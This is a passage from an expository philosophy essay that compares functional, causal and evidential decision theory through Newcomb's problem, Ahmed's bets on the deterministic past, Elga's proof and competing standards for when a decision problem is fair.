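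But if FDT's supporters accept this verdict, they can't recommend one-boxing simply because one-boxers end up richer, since one-boxers end up richer in this case too. To show that two-boxing earns more, they have to compare people of the same nationality, much as a causal decision theorist insists on comparing people who face the same boxes.

Levinstein and Soares run into the same difficulty with the Murder Lesion problem. An agent can shoot a despot, which is worth 10 if she hits and −30 if she misses. Not shooting is worth 0. A fifth of the population has a lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but makes their hands shake. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss. One in ten people without it shoot, and they always hit. Two thirds of those who shoot therefore have the lesion, and shooters average about −17.

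In the version Levinstein and Soares analyze, the lesion changes how often people shoot or hold back automatically, whatever FDT recommends. When FDT controls the act, the chance of a lesion stays at 20 percent, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 and FDT recommends it. Levinstein and Soares accept that people who shoot may do worse on average, but they attribute this to factors outside FDT's control, just as two-boxers explain the empty box in Newcomb's problem by factors outside their control.

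MacAskill also argues that there is no sharp boundary between reading a trait and modeling a mind. One could turn a gene into a full predictor in many small steps, and at some step FDT would switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one. Demski replies that other theories have similar thresholds, since a small physical change can alter the causal structure of a problem and reverse CDT's advice.

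Uncertainty about how the predictor works makes the switch less arbitrary. Suppose an agent has credence *d* that the predictor models her reasoning with 99 percent accuracy, and puts the rest of her credence in the box's contents having nothing to do with her reasoning. If she follows FDT, she calculates that taking one box gains her an expected 980,000*d* − 1,000 dollars, so she should do it if *d* is above about 0.1 percent. She would therefore one-box against almost any predictor whose methods she did not know. This doesn't help if there is no fact about whether the predictor is modeling her.

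### Supposing that mathematics is different

FDT treats the agent's decision procedure as a mathematical function. If it returns "one box" on a given input, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. To consider taking two boxes, the agent has to suppose something mathematically false. Schwarz raises three difficulties about this:

- In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from a false supposition, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and it would also be full.
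- The agent presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic while she makes the supposition. Arithmetic may entail that the supposition is false, in which case her credences no longer obey the laws of probability.
- If the function gave a different output for this problem, it might also give different outputs for others. FDT could then recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

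MacAskill adds that if even one sum had a different answer, the laws of nature would be unrecognizable, and there might be no atoms and so no boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unsettled conjecture were false, even when it could not be false. People can also think about how others would have predicted a different decision. But the mathematician does not yet know whether the conjecture could be false. An FDT agent has the same uncertainty about her decision early in her deliberation, yet she is meant to reason the same way when she is almost certain what her procedure will recommend.

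Schwarz suggests that the agent could avoid supposing false mathematics by supposing instead that she is the kind of person who takes two boxes, which might have been true. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar proposal, in which she imagines using a different decision function, and find that it doesn't remove the difficulty. The predictor modeled the function she actually uses, so she still has to work out how the prediction would have differed. FDT may be able to avoid impossible suppositions, but it still needs an account of what else would change under the supposition she makes.

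They also argue that CDT relies on impossibilities. In their view, varying an agent's act while holding fixed the output of her decision function is like imagining a working calculator that displays 3159 when the sum is still 7336. Schwarz denies that causal decision theorists do this. He says that when they consider what would happen if the agent took one box, they imagine her decision function recommending one box. Demski thinks that every theory will eventually face the problem, because a complete physical description of the world is itself mathematical. He grants that it would seem damning if some other approach could avoid it.

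### Whether two systems run the same algorithm

MacAskill's most basic objection also uses calculators. A foreign calculator works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none and omits it wherever ours shows one. If the minus sign means the same there as here, the machine computes a sum and then reverses its sign. If it marks positive numbers there, the machine computes the same sums as ours. MacAskill concludes that there are only two physical processes, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret their displays. If so, FDT's advice also depends on interpretation, because whether a predictor has run your algorithm does.

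Most attempts to say when a physical system runs an algorithm rely on a mapping from physical states to computational ones, and there are often many such mappings. Some process in the US economy might happen to match an agent's decision procedure under one of them, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing with her choice of boxes. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must rule this out. He thinks we need facts about which computations are running for other purposes too, such as deciding whether an organism is suffering.

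FDT needs an account of how far one procedure's output varies with another's, and that account cannot rest on correlation alone. Suppose the agent used ordinary credences and asked how much she would expect to win if she learned that her procedure recommends two-boxing. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), points out that this brings back the smoking lesion problem, because learning that her procedure recommends smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Counting only her correlations with other algorithms does not help, since an algorithm could check people for the lesion and harm those who have it.

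*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes an approach meant to work without a general answer. The agent starts from CDT's recommendation and looks for processes whose outputs match those of her own decision process, perhaps after some relabeling. She departs from CDT only when she finds a match that she can test and gain from. The foreign calculator matches ours once you allow for the minus sign, but nobody has found a usable match between a person's decisions and the US economy. If a predictor bases its prediction on a gene, she finds no match and takes both boxes.

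This proposal handles the calculators well, since it doesn't require anyone to decide what the minus sign really means. But it will not persuade a causal decision theorist, who already agrees that the twins' choices will match but denies that this is a reason to cooperate. It also implies that two agents in the same situation can rightly choose differently because one is better at finding matches.

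Formal work can specify how predictors and copies depend on the agent's policy. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) does this by including in each decision problem a function that takes the agent's policy and returns theirs. For an effective copy, the function returns the agent's own policy. This is enough for a thought experiment that stipulates a perfect twin, but with a real partner, someone would have to find out what the function is.

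Yudkowsky and Soares say that finding this out is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Levinstein and Soares say that there is no full theory of logically impossible suppositions or of similarity between algorithms, and that FDT can't succeed without one unless someone finds another way to formulate FDT.

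## The case for holding the past fixed

CDT avoids these difficulties because a CDT agent never has to work out what else would be different if an algorithm had a different output. She holds fixed everything her act does not cause, and causal decision theorists give four main arguments for this. The arguments are hardest to defend in a deterministic world, where facts she cannot affect determine what she will do.

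### Dominance

The best-known argument for two-boxing has three premises:

1. The opaque box is already full or already empty, and the agent's choice has no influence on which.
2. In either case, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one.
3. If one act does better than another in every state of the world, and the agent is certain that her choice has no influence on which state is actual, she should prefer that act.

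The last premise is the causal dominance principle. The condition about influence rules out the student's argument for not studying.

Causal decision theorists think that an agent should hold the past fixed if her act cannot influence it. She cannot change whether the box is empty or full, and in either case two-boxing gets her an extra $1,000. Lewis's formula gives the same result because it weights the outcomes of both acts by the same credences.

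One-boxers reply that dominance reasoning requires a stricter condition, under which each state must have the same probability whichever act the agent performs. Newcomb's problem does not meet this condition, since the million is far more likely to be there if she takes one box. The dominance argument compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, and $1,000 with nothing, but it never compares the two outcomes she can realistically expect, $1,000,000 and $1,000.

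A result in Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* shows that neither side can win by appealing to dominance alone. If a theory scores each act using the agent's probabilities on the supposition that she performs it, then it validates dominance reasoning whenever the states have the same probabilities whichever act is supposed. EDT needs probabilistic independence for this, while standard CDT needs only causal independence. Each theory therefore supports its own dominance principle, and someone who doubts CDT has no reason to accept CDT's. Some two-boxers also doubt the causal dominance principle, including Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, who present counterexamples to it in *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2018) and defend two-boxing on other grounds.

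### The well-informed friend

Suppose the opaque box has a glass back, and a friend of the agent's is standing behind it. The friend knows everything the agent knows, can also see what is in the box, and wants the agent to leave with as much money as possible. Whether the friend sees a million dollars or nothing, she hopes the agent will take both boxes. The agent can work this out without hearing from her friend, and it seems foolish to ignore the advice she knows a better-informed friend would give.

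Kment gives a version in which the adviser is the agent herself with more information, and traces the idea to Nozick's 1969 paper. The argument rests on the principle that you should defer to someone who shares your aims and knows more than you do. It improves on dominance because people accept this principle for other reasons.

A one-boxer can agree that someone who knows what is in the boxes should take both. Even an EDT agent would take both if she could see inside, because her choice would no longer be evidence of anything she cared about. But the agent in Newcomb's problem cannot see inside, and one-boxing is still strong evidence that she will get the million, so advice that suits someone who can see inside may not suit her.

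The friend's advice is also odd because it is the same whatever she sees, so hearing it would tell the agent nothing about the box. When agents follow the advice, their friends are nearly always looking at an empty box. A causal decision theorist will answer that those friends are still right, since an agent with an empty box would only lose $1,000 by leaving the other one behind. To resist this answer, the one-boxer has to limit the principle of deference. A case outside Newcomb's problem where the principle fails would help her, and determinism provides one.

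### Managing the news

Lewis charged that EDT recommends an irrational policy of managing the news. An agent manages the news when she chooses an act because it would be evidence of something good, even though the act does nothing to cause that good thing. The homeowner who pays the blackmailer for proof that she has no termites is a clear example. Lewis thought one-boxers make the same mistake when they give up $1,000 for good news about the opaque box.

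In 1954 the philosopher Michael Dummett described a case in which acting for the sake of such a sign seems sensible. Suppose you notice that whenever you say "Click!" before opening an envelope, it turns out not to contain a bill. You keep this up for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to keep saying "Click!", despite the objection that this is pointless because the envelope either contains a bill already or does not. His reason was that the evidence is "not merely collected but brought about".

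*"Click!" Bait for Causalists* (Price and Liu 2018) turns this into a Newcomb problem by charging you tuppence for each "Click!". Keeping quiet now dominates, since it saves tuppence whether or not there is a bill. But if your bills average more than tuppence an envelope, it is hard to believe that you should keep quiet.

The example supports one-boxing less than it seems to. Dummett stipulates that the correlation has no ordinary causal explanation. After months of success, a causal decision theorist might well suspect an unfamiliar kind of influence and pay the tuppence on causal grounds. In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows that the correlation has an ordinary explanation, because the predictor examined her before filling the box. A causal decision theorist can therefore say "Click!" in Dummett's example and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

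FDT's supporters can answer Lewis differently. They refuse to pay the blackmailer, so they do not seek good news for its own sake. The strength of this answer depends on how good their reason is for treating a predictor differently from termites.

### What a choice can bring about

These three arguments rest on the view that people deliberate in order to bring things about, so anything a choice cannot affect belongs to the circumstances in which the agent chooses. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, take Newcomb's problem to show that an agent must think about what each act would achieve, not just whether it would be good news.

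An example from Kment shows that "bring about" needs some care. You and Mary each have a button, and if either of you presses one today, the world will improve tomorrow. You can press yours only before 8 p.m., and you are certain that Mary will press hers soon afterwards. Pressing your button would cause the improvement, but Mary will cause it if you don't, so you have no reason to press unless you care who gets the credit. The rule that an agent should choose the act with the best effects therefore cannot be quite right. Kment proposes that she should hold fixed all the facts her decision does not affect, and ask which option is best given those facts.

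One-boxers can question whether an agent's control stops at what she causes. In *Can you control the past?*, Joe Carlsmith considers a prisoner's dilemma between two perfect deterministic copies of a program that receive exactly the same inputs. Whatever one copy writes on its whiteboard, the other writes too, even if it is light-years away. Carlsmith concludes that you can "control" events with which you have no causal interaction, and calls this extremely weird. A causal decision theorist can agree that the copies always write the same thing but deny that this is control, because the distant copy "controls" you in exactly the same sense, and most people would not call that control.

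Price and Liu ask what entitles her to reject it. They present a dilemma about how she decides whether one thing causes another:

- She may use a test that does not mention rational choice, such as a rule that causes never come later than their effects. She then has to explain why rational agents should always go by that test, even in a case like "Click!".
- She may say that A causes B when it makes sense to do A in order to get B. She then cannot use causation to settle whether one-boxing makes sense, because she needs to know whether it makes sense before she can say what it causes.

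A causal decision theorist will probably take the first option and propose the randomized experiment as her test of causation. This is a respectable test, and it can be stated without mentioning rationality. But it does not answer Price and Liu's question, because an agent making her own choice still needs a reason to rely on what happens to people whose choices someone else assigned.

### A bet on the distant past

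In a deterministic world, the complete state of the world at any one time and the laws of nature determine everything that happens at every other time. An agent can change neither the past nor the laws. If she takes both as given, as Kment's principle seems to require, they leave only one act she could perform. Schwarz points out in *Decision-making under determinism* that we cannot hold both the past and the laws fixed and still vary the choice.

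Arif Ahmed devised bets that exploit this conflict. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie is certain that the world is deterministic. She can place Bet 1 by raising her hand or Bet 2 by lowering it. Both are bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determined that she would now lower her hand.

| | P is true | P is false |
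|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Suzie cannot affect what the world was like in 10 million BC, so CDT uses the same credence *p* in P to score both bets. Bet 1 scores 10*p* − (1 − *p*), or 11*p* − 1, and Bet 2 scores *p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 11*p* − 10. Bet 1 scores $9 higher whatever *p* is, so CDT recommends it.

But Suzie can work out the result of each bet in advance. If she raises her hand, the past did not determine that she would lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers her hand, P is true and she wins $1. CDT therefore recommends a bet she is certain to lose over Bet 2, which she is certain to win. EDT recommends Bet 2.

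This is Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, except that the distant past replaces the predictor. Ahmed gives two reasons to think it is worse for CDT. First, many thoughtful people would take both boxes even against a perfect predictor, but everyone he asked about Suzie, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. The causal decision theorists among them denied that CDT recommends Bet 1. Second, nobody sensible believes in supernatural predictors, but plenty of sensible people believe in determinism and still think they make choices. The first reason rests on an informal poll, but the second would matter even if opinion were divided.

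One-boxers can also use Suzie's case as a counterexample to deferring to a well-informed friend. A friend who knew whether P was true would see that Bet 1 pays $9 more in either case, and would recommend it if she reasoned as the friend behind the box does. Suzie would lose a dollar by following that advice. If P is true, the past and the laws rule out her raising her hand, so they also rule out her winning the $10.

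Some causal decision theorists object that the table is misleading because Suzie knows she cannot win or lose $10. They would cross out those two entries, leaving her a choice between losing $1 and winning $1. Ahmed replies that standard CDT does not allow this. As long as Suzie thinks she might lower her hand, she has some credence in P, and CDT uses that same credence to evaluate raising it.

Others say that if the past determines what Suzie does, she isn't choosing at all. Ahmed answers with a version in which the laws involve chance. The agent is 80 percent confident that the past state favors her lowering her hand if she lowers it, and only 20 percent confident if she raises it:

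| | Past favors lowering | Past does not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | Wins $3 | Loses $1 |
| Lower hand | Wins $1 | Loses $3 |

Raising her hand dominates by $2, but on average people who raise it lose 20 cents and people who lower it win 20 cents. This version avoids the objection about free choice, but it is a weaker challenge to CDT because neither act now guarantees a loss. It is an ordinary Newcomb problem with a rather unreliable predictor, and causal decision theorists already accept that the dominant act goes with lower winnings in such problems.

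### A bet on the laws, and Elga's proof

Ahmed's other bet concerns the laws themselves. In Elga's (2021) version, from *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, D is the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold without exception. The agent's evidence favors D, so her credence in it is above one half. She endorses D by raising her hand or denies it by keeping her hand down, and she cares only about being right. It seems obvious that she should endorse D.

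Whether CDT agrees depends on what would have happened if she had acted differently. According to Lewis, the past would have been the same until shortly before her act, and then a tiny violation of the actual laws, a "small miracle", would have allowed her to do something else. This account gives strange results when the bet is about those laws:

| | If she endorsed D | If she denied D |
|---|---|---|
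| D is true and she will endorse it | Right | Right, because of the miracle |
| D is true and she will deny it | Wrong, because of the miracle | Wrong |
| D is false | Wrong | Right |

Denying D does at least as well as endorsing it in every row, so on this account CDT never favors endorsing D, however strong the evidence for D.

In *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016), Cian Dorr rejects Lewis's account. He argues that if you had acted differently in a deterministic world, the laws would have held and history would have been very slightly different all the way back. With Dorr's conditionals, CDT endorses D. It also recommends that Suzie take Bet 2, because the state of the world in 10 million BC varies with her choice under these conditionals. But a theorist who adopts them can no longer say that the past would have been the same whatever the agent did, which was the reason for taking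 both boxes when the prize depends on the past.

Elga proves that no other way of supposing an act avoids this conflict. His proof covers every theory that scores an act by averaging the values of its possible results, weighted by the agent's probabilities on the supposition that she performs it. EDT and the standard versions of CDT are all theories of this kind and differ only in how they suppose the act.

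His proof pairs the bet on the laws with a second problem, "Newcomb on the past". The agent and her credences are the same. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that she now raises her hand. She gets a large prize M if H is true, and a small prize T if she keeps her hand down:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raises her hand | M | 0 |
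| Keeps it down | M + T | T |

H is about 1900, so she cannot affect whether it is true. Keeping her hand down gains her T either way, just as taking both boxes gains $1,000. A causal decision theorist will therefore want to say that she should keep her hand down, however large M is.

Write R(X) for the probability of X on the supposition that she raises her hand, and L(X) for its probability on the supposition that she leaves it down. The proof can then go as follows:

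1. If D is true and she raises her hand, H must be true. So R(D) is at most R(H).
2. If D and H were both true, she would have to raise her hand. So if she leaves it down and H is true, D must be false, and L(H) is at most L(not D).
3. Leaving her hand down has to score higher for every M and T. If R(H) were greater than L(H) by even one percentage point, raising it would score higher once M was more than 100 times T. So R(H) is at most L(H).
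4. Putting these together, R(D) ≤ R(H) ≤ L(H) ≤ L(not D).
5. In the bet on the laws, endorsing D scores R(D) and denying it scores L(not D). So endorsing D can never score higher than denying it.

A theory of this kind that always keeps the hand down in the "Newcomb on the past" problem therefore cannot favor endorsing the laws, even when the evidence for them is overwhelming. Elga, a causal decision theorist, admits that he finds each of the conflicting claims attractive and wishes he did not have to choose between them.

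The proof is not a problem for EDT, which recommends raising the hand when the large prize is big enough. It also has less force for anyone who thinks that Suzie should take Bet 2. In both Suzie's problem and Newcomb on the past, one act dominates and the other is correlated with a better past, so someone who has already rejected dominance for Suzie has little reason to insist on it here.

### Repairs that restrict dominance

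A causal decision theorist could tell Suzie to take Bet 1. James Joyce defends a similar verdict. He argues that if the past and the laws determine an agent's act, she has no real choice, so she should consider only the possibility that determinism is false. Kment objects that this would be disastrous for someone nearly certain of determinism. Suppose she can either bet on determinism, winning $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false, or bet against it, losing $1,000,000 if it is true and winning $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, she should bet against it to win the $1.

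Sandgren and Williamson would rather change CDT. In their example, Simone is certain of determinism and 99 percent confident of a proposition about the past. A bet on the proposition wins her a car worth $10,000 if it is true and loses her $10 if it is false. She also knows that if it is true, the past and the laws determine that she will not bet. CDT assigns the bet an expected value of 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10, or about $9,900, even though the only possible outcome of betting is that she loses $10.

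Under their "selective" CDT, Simone ignores any outcome that she is certain would violate the laws. She then adjusts her credences over the remaining outcomes, separately for each act. Betting now scores −$10 and refusing scores 0, so she refuses. Suzie takes Bet 2 for the same reason. In an ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent does not know that any particular outcome would violate the laws, so she ignores nothing and takes both boxes as before.

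This repair gives up the unrestricted dominance principle and does not handle bets on the laws. Williamson and Sandgren deal with those bets separately in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*. One of their proposals is to let impossible worlds count when assessing what would have happened, so that the laws need not fail whenever someone acts differently.

Kment argues that selective CDT also fails when an agent can win or lose lawfully whichever act she chooses. His example uses Suzie's proposition P and a coin tossed yesterday with a 60 percent chance of landing tails. Raising your hand wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Lowering it wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. If you raise your hand, P is false, so you win only with heads, a 40 percent chance. If you lower it, P is true, so you win with tails, a 60 percent chance. But no outcome is certain to violate the laws,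 so selective CDT ignores nothing. With a credence *p* in P, it scores raising at 0.6*p* + 0.4 and lowering at 0.6*p*, so it recommends raising, the worse bet.

In Kment's own theory, the agent scores each act by assuming that the facts she cannot affect allow her to perform it. If she is certain that those facts leave all her options open, the assumption makes no difference and she follows CDT. If she is certain that they settle what she will do, and so allow only the act she actually performs, then assuming that they allow an act amounts to assuming that she performs it, and her scores match EDT's. If she is unsure, she takes a weighted average of the CDT and EDT scores.

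This handles Simone, Suzie and the coin, but it implies that an agent who is certain of determinism should take one box in Newcomb's problem, which is a serious drawback for a causal decision theorist. The theory's recommendation can also change abruptly. Suppose the agent thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty, and that the predictor is 99 percent reliable. If she believes that the past made one of her acts 99.99 percent likely but did not determine it, one-boxing scores $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she becomes certain that the past determined her act, the scores become $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that this is unsurprising, because the probabilities that matter jump at the same point. That explains how the theory produces the change, but someone who thinks causal influence is what matters may still wonder why the last hundredth of a percentage point should be decisive,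 since the agent has no more influence over the box before the change than after it.

Kment's theory can also recommend betting against laws that the agent thinks are probably true. Suppose she is 60 percent confident that D is true and determines that she will deny it, 10 percent confident that D is true and determines that she will endorse it, and 30 percent confident that D is false and both acts are open to her. Overall, she is 70 percent confident that D is true. But she can endorse D only in the last two cases, and given those cases, the probability that D is true is 0.1/0.4, or one quarter. She can deny D only in the first and last cases, and given those, the probability that D is false is 0.3/0.9, or one third. Since one third is higher, she should deny D on Kment's theory. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but it contradicts the judgment about the laws that made Elga's proof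 seem troubling.

### Repairs that keep dominance

Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, tries to hold both the past and the laws fixed. On his account, if you had chosen differently, no law would have been violated and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. In a deterministic world, those initial conditions and the laws together entail the choice you actually made. To avoid concluding that you would have made that choice anyway, Gallow rejects a standard principle about conditionals. The principle says that if two things would each have been true, whatever they jointly entail would have been true too.

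He applies this to an agent who is certain that no law will ever be violated. Bet A pays $10 if no law is ever violated and nothing otherwise. Bet B pays $1 if no law is ever violated and $11 otherwise. On Lewis's account, whichever bet she takes, the laws would have been violated if she had taken the other. If she expects to take A and win $10, she thinks B would have paid $11. If she expects to take B and win $1, she thinks A would have paid nothing. CDT therefore recommends B, although she is certain that A pays more. On Gallow's account, the laws would have held either way, so CDT recommends A. He gets the same result for a parallel bet on the initial conditions of the universe.

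This avoids Elga's conflict, because his proof requires that an agent never give a positive probability to an impossible combination of past, laws and act. The drawback is a less orderly logic of conditionals, in which it can be risky to combine two things that would have been true. The repair also doesn't seem to help Suzie. If the past and the laws would have been the same whatever she did, then whether P is true would have been the same too, and Bet 1 still dominates.

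Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2023) questions whether the agent should use the same credences in both of Elga's problems, rather than disputing the conditionals. The prizes affect what she expects to do, which affects what she thinks the laws predicted and so how she scores her acts. In Newcomb on the past, she becomes confident that she will keep her hand down and that H is false. In the bet on the laws, she may become confident that she will raise her hand and that H is true. By the time she acts, her credences in the two problems differ, so Elga's inequalities no longer apply to a single set of probabilities.

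Fusco illustrates this with someone in Hoboken who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that he would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that he would go. He starts out 75 percent confident that he will stay and that the money is in Hoboken, so staying has an expected payoff of $7.50 and going has one of $3.75. On Skyrms's standard account of how a CDT agent revises such credences, he becomes more confident that he will do whichever act currently has the higher expected payoff, so he stays and collects $10. But if he became confident that he was going, the expected payoff of going would be nearly $15 and that of staying almost nothing. Fusco's version of CDT permits him to reason his way to Secaucus, even though his prospects look worse during part of his deliberation.

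Fusco therefore gives up the requirement that each step of deliberation improve the agent's prospects. Her result is also weaker than the one Elga wanted, since he thought that the agent *should* endorse the laws and Fusco concludes only that she *may*. When a single act settles both of Elga's problems at once, Fusco adds up the prizes. Keeping the hand down then dominates only if T is worth more than being right about the laws. If T is worth less, CDT does not already require keeping the hand down, and either act may be permissible.

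Fusco's approach works only if the agent's expectations affect which act scores higher. In Suzie's problem they don't, because Bet 1 is $9 ahead at every credence. However Suzie deliberates, a theory that respects causal dominance requires her to raise her hand, and she loses a dollar.

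## What makes a decision problem fair

A loss like Suzie's counts against a decision theory only if the problem is a fair test, because someone can always invent a problem on which a given theory does badly. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, observes that for almost any pair of theories there are cases where one does better on average than the other. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. This is usually terrible advice, but people who follow it will get rich if a reliable predictor rewards them and punishes everyone else. Their wealth is not a reason to adopt the theory.

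Many causal decision theorists think that one-boxers get rich in much the same way, because the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this explains a theory's success only if we already have other grounds for thinking the theory irrational. We know that alphabetical decision theory is bad from its record in other problems, but whether one-boxing is rational is the point in dispute. So we need to say what makes the alphabet game unfair, and then check whether Newcomb's problem is unfair for the same reason.

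### Payoffs that depend only on choices

In LessWrong's *Fair problem class*, Yudkowsky defines a problem as fair if agents' payoffs depend only on their choices and policies, and not directly on their algorithms. (A policy specifies a choice for each thing the agent might observe.) If an experimenter pays $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y, the problem is fair, since it doesn't matter why anyone chooses X. If he instead pays the $10 only to agents who choose X because it comes before Y in the alphabet, the problem is unfair, since someone who chooses X because she wants the money makes the same choice but gets nothing.

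Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in the problem at hand. The first condition rules out misleading the agent, for example by telling her that A pays $10 and B pays nothing when the reverse is true. The second rules out a mind reader who gives a million dollars to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. CDT agents would collect that million, but we could not infer anything from this about how to play Newcomb's problem itself.

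Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard because the predictor treats all predictable one-boxers alike, however they reach their decision. In Yudkowsky and Soares's words, the predictor "doesn't punish rational agents; she punishes two-boxers". They agree that penalizing an agent for having a particular decision procedure is unfair, but they think the agent has some control over what she chooses.

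(Nozick's original version falls slightly short of the standard. His predictor leaves the opaque box empty if she expects the agent to decide by a random method such as tossing a coin. Someone who one-boxes on a coin toss therefore does worse than someone who one-boxes after reflection.)

### The same facts for both agents

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's decisions from doing well because of one's opportunities. He holds that two agents' winnings show who chose better only if they had an equal opportunity to succeed, meaning that their circumstances did not differ systematically. He uses "circumstance" to mean what Lewis calls a dependency hypothesis, which specifies what each of an agent's acts would bring about. On this standard, a comparison is fair only if both agents face the same dependency hypothesis. For averages over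 many rounds, each hypothesis must come up equally often for both.

Wells gives an example that meets the standard. A box contains either a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, depending on the toss of a fair coin, and an agent may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Agents who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and agents who pay lose $2,000. Every agent faces the same odds, so we can blame the losses on the decision to pay.

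In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers usually face a full box and two-boxers usually face an empty one, so it is unfair to compare their average winnings. The alphabet game fails both this standard and Yudkowsky's. An alphabetical agent would get $10 for choosing X, and anyone else would get nothing for it, so the two face different dependency hypotheses.

Unlike choice-only fairness, which is a property of a problem, equal-circumstances fairness is a property of a comparison between agents. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept some comparisons within Newcomb's problem as fair. For example, when the predictor errs about a two-boxer, she faces a full box and leaves with $1,000 more than a one-boxer whose box is also full.

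### The $20 bill

The two sides disagree about whether some problems are fair. Arbital's *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* gives the clearest example. A $20 bill is lying in the street. Two days ago Omega, a stock character who predicts people almost perfectly, bombed an orphanage if the LDT algorithm's output is to pick up the bill. A CDT agent and an LDT agent both come across the bill, and we can assume both know about Omega and care about orphans.

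The LDT agent leaves the $20 bill where it is. The CDT agent picks it up and tells her she was silly to leave it, since Omega has already gone and anyone who passed could have taken it.

The CDT agent argues that the orphanage is either standing or in ruins, that this fact is the same for her and the LDT agent, and that either of them would gain $20 by picking up the bill. She concludes that the comparison is fair and that the LDT agent has thrown away $20.

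The LDT agent reasons that if her algorithm's output were to pick up the bill, Omega would have bombed the orphanage. Omega's decision has no such connection with the CDT agent's choice. In her view, they face different payoffs:

| | CDT agent | LDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up the bill | Gains $20 | Gains $20, but Omega has bombed an orphanage |
| Leaves the bill | Gains nothing | Gains nothing |

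One agent would lose far more than the other by making the same choice, so she considers the problem unfair. She thinks the CDT agent disagrees because CDT agents ignore Newcomblike dependence when they choose, and so can mistake a problem that singles out LDT agents for one that treats everyone alike.

Omega could make the problem choice-only by basing the bombing on whoever is going to walk past, instead of on the LDT algorithm. A CDT agent would then pick up the bill, and Omega, foreseeing this, would have bombed the orphanage. An LDT agent would leave the bill, and the orphanage would be safe. But the causal decision theorist would object to the comparison, because the orphanage was already in ruins when the CDT agent arrived and she could do nothing about it.

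The original version poses a problem for some of LDT's supporters, who had argued that nobody loses by moving from CDT to LDT because LDT agents end up rich on every problem that is fair to CDT and on many others. The bill is fair by CDT's standard, but the LDT agent ends up $20 behind. Arbital concedes that this technically refutes the claim. The two classes of fair problem overlap, and neither contains the other.

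### Choices that nobody makes

Explaining why the original version is unfair is harder than it looks. The LDT algorithm's actual output is to leave the bill, so Omega bombed nothing. If we sent all kinds of agents down the street, everyone who picked up the bill would gain $20, everyone who left it would gain nothing, and the orphanage would still be standing. In a record of these outcomes, payoffs would appear to depend only on choices.

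The unfairness appears only when we ask what would have happened if an LDT agent had picked up the bill. We can't learn this from the record, because no LDT agent ever picks it up. A causal decision theorist holds the past fixed and concludes that the agent would have gained $20 like anyone else. A supporter of LDT supposes that the agent's algorithm had a different output and concludes that Omega would have bombed the orphanage.

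Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor raises the same difficulty. No CDT agent ever takes one box, so to decide whether the problem treats CDT agents like everyone else, we have to ask what one of them would have received if she had. The answers reverse the verdicts about the bill:

| Choice that nobody makes | Holding the past fixed | Varying the algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|
| An LDT agent picks up the bill | She gains $20, as a CDT agent does: fair | She gains $20 and Omega has bombed an orphanage, unlike for a CDT agent: unfair |
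| A CDT agent takes one box | She gets nothing, though an LDT agent gets $1,000,000: unfair | She gets $1,000,000, as an LDT agent does: fair |

The two standards therefore have more in common than their definitions suggest. Two agents who face the same dependency hypothesis would get the same results from the same acts, and choice-only fairness also requires that agents would get the same results from the same choices. The standards give opposite verdicts because CDT and LDT disagree about counterfactuals, in this case about what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently. Applying either standard requires first taking a position on that question.

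Schwarz made a similar complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory*. The draft he refereed called a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's actual and counterfactual behavior in that problem, and he asked which kind of dependence it meant. If it means evidential dependence, EDT agents will often do better than FDT agents. If it means subjunctive dependence, causal decision theorists will accept the standard but deny that Newcomb's problem meets it, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box. Schwarz grants that on some reading FDT agents achieve more in many fair problems, but thinks this reading is tailored to FDT.

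Judging fairness only by the record of actual choices and payoffs would favor neither side, but it would count as fair some problems that everyone considers unfair. Suppose the experimenter with the alphabetical rule also pays $1 for choosing Y. Anyone who doesn't choose alphabetically would get nothing for X, so she sensibly chooses Y. In the record, everyone who chose X got $10 and everyone who chose Y got $1, so those who chose Y appear to have made a foolish mistake.

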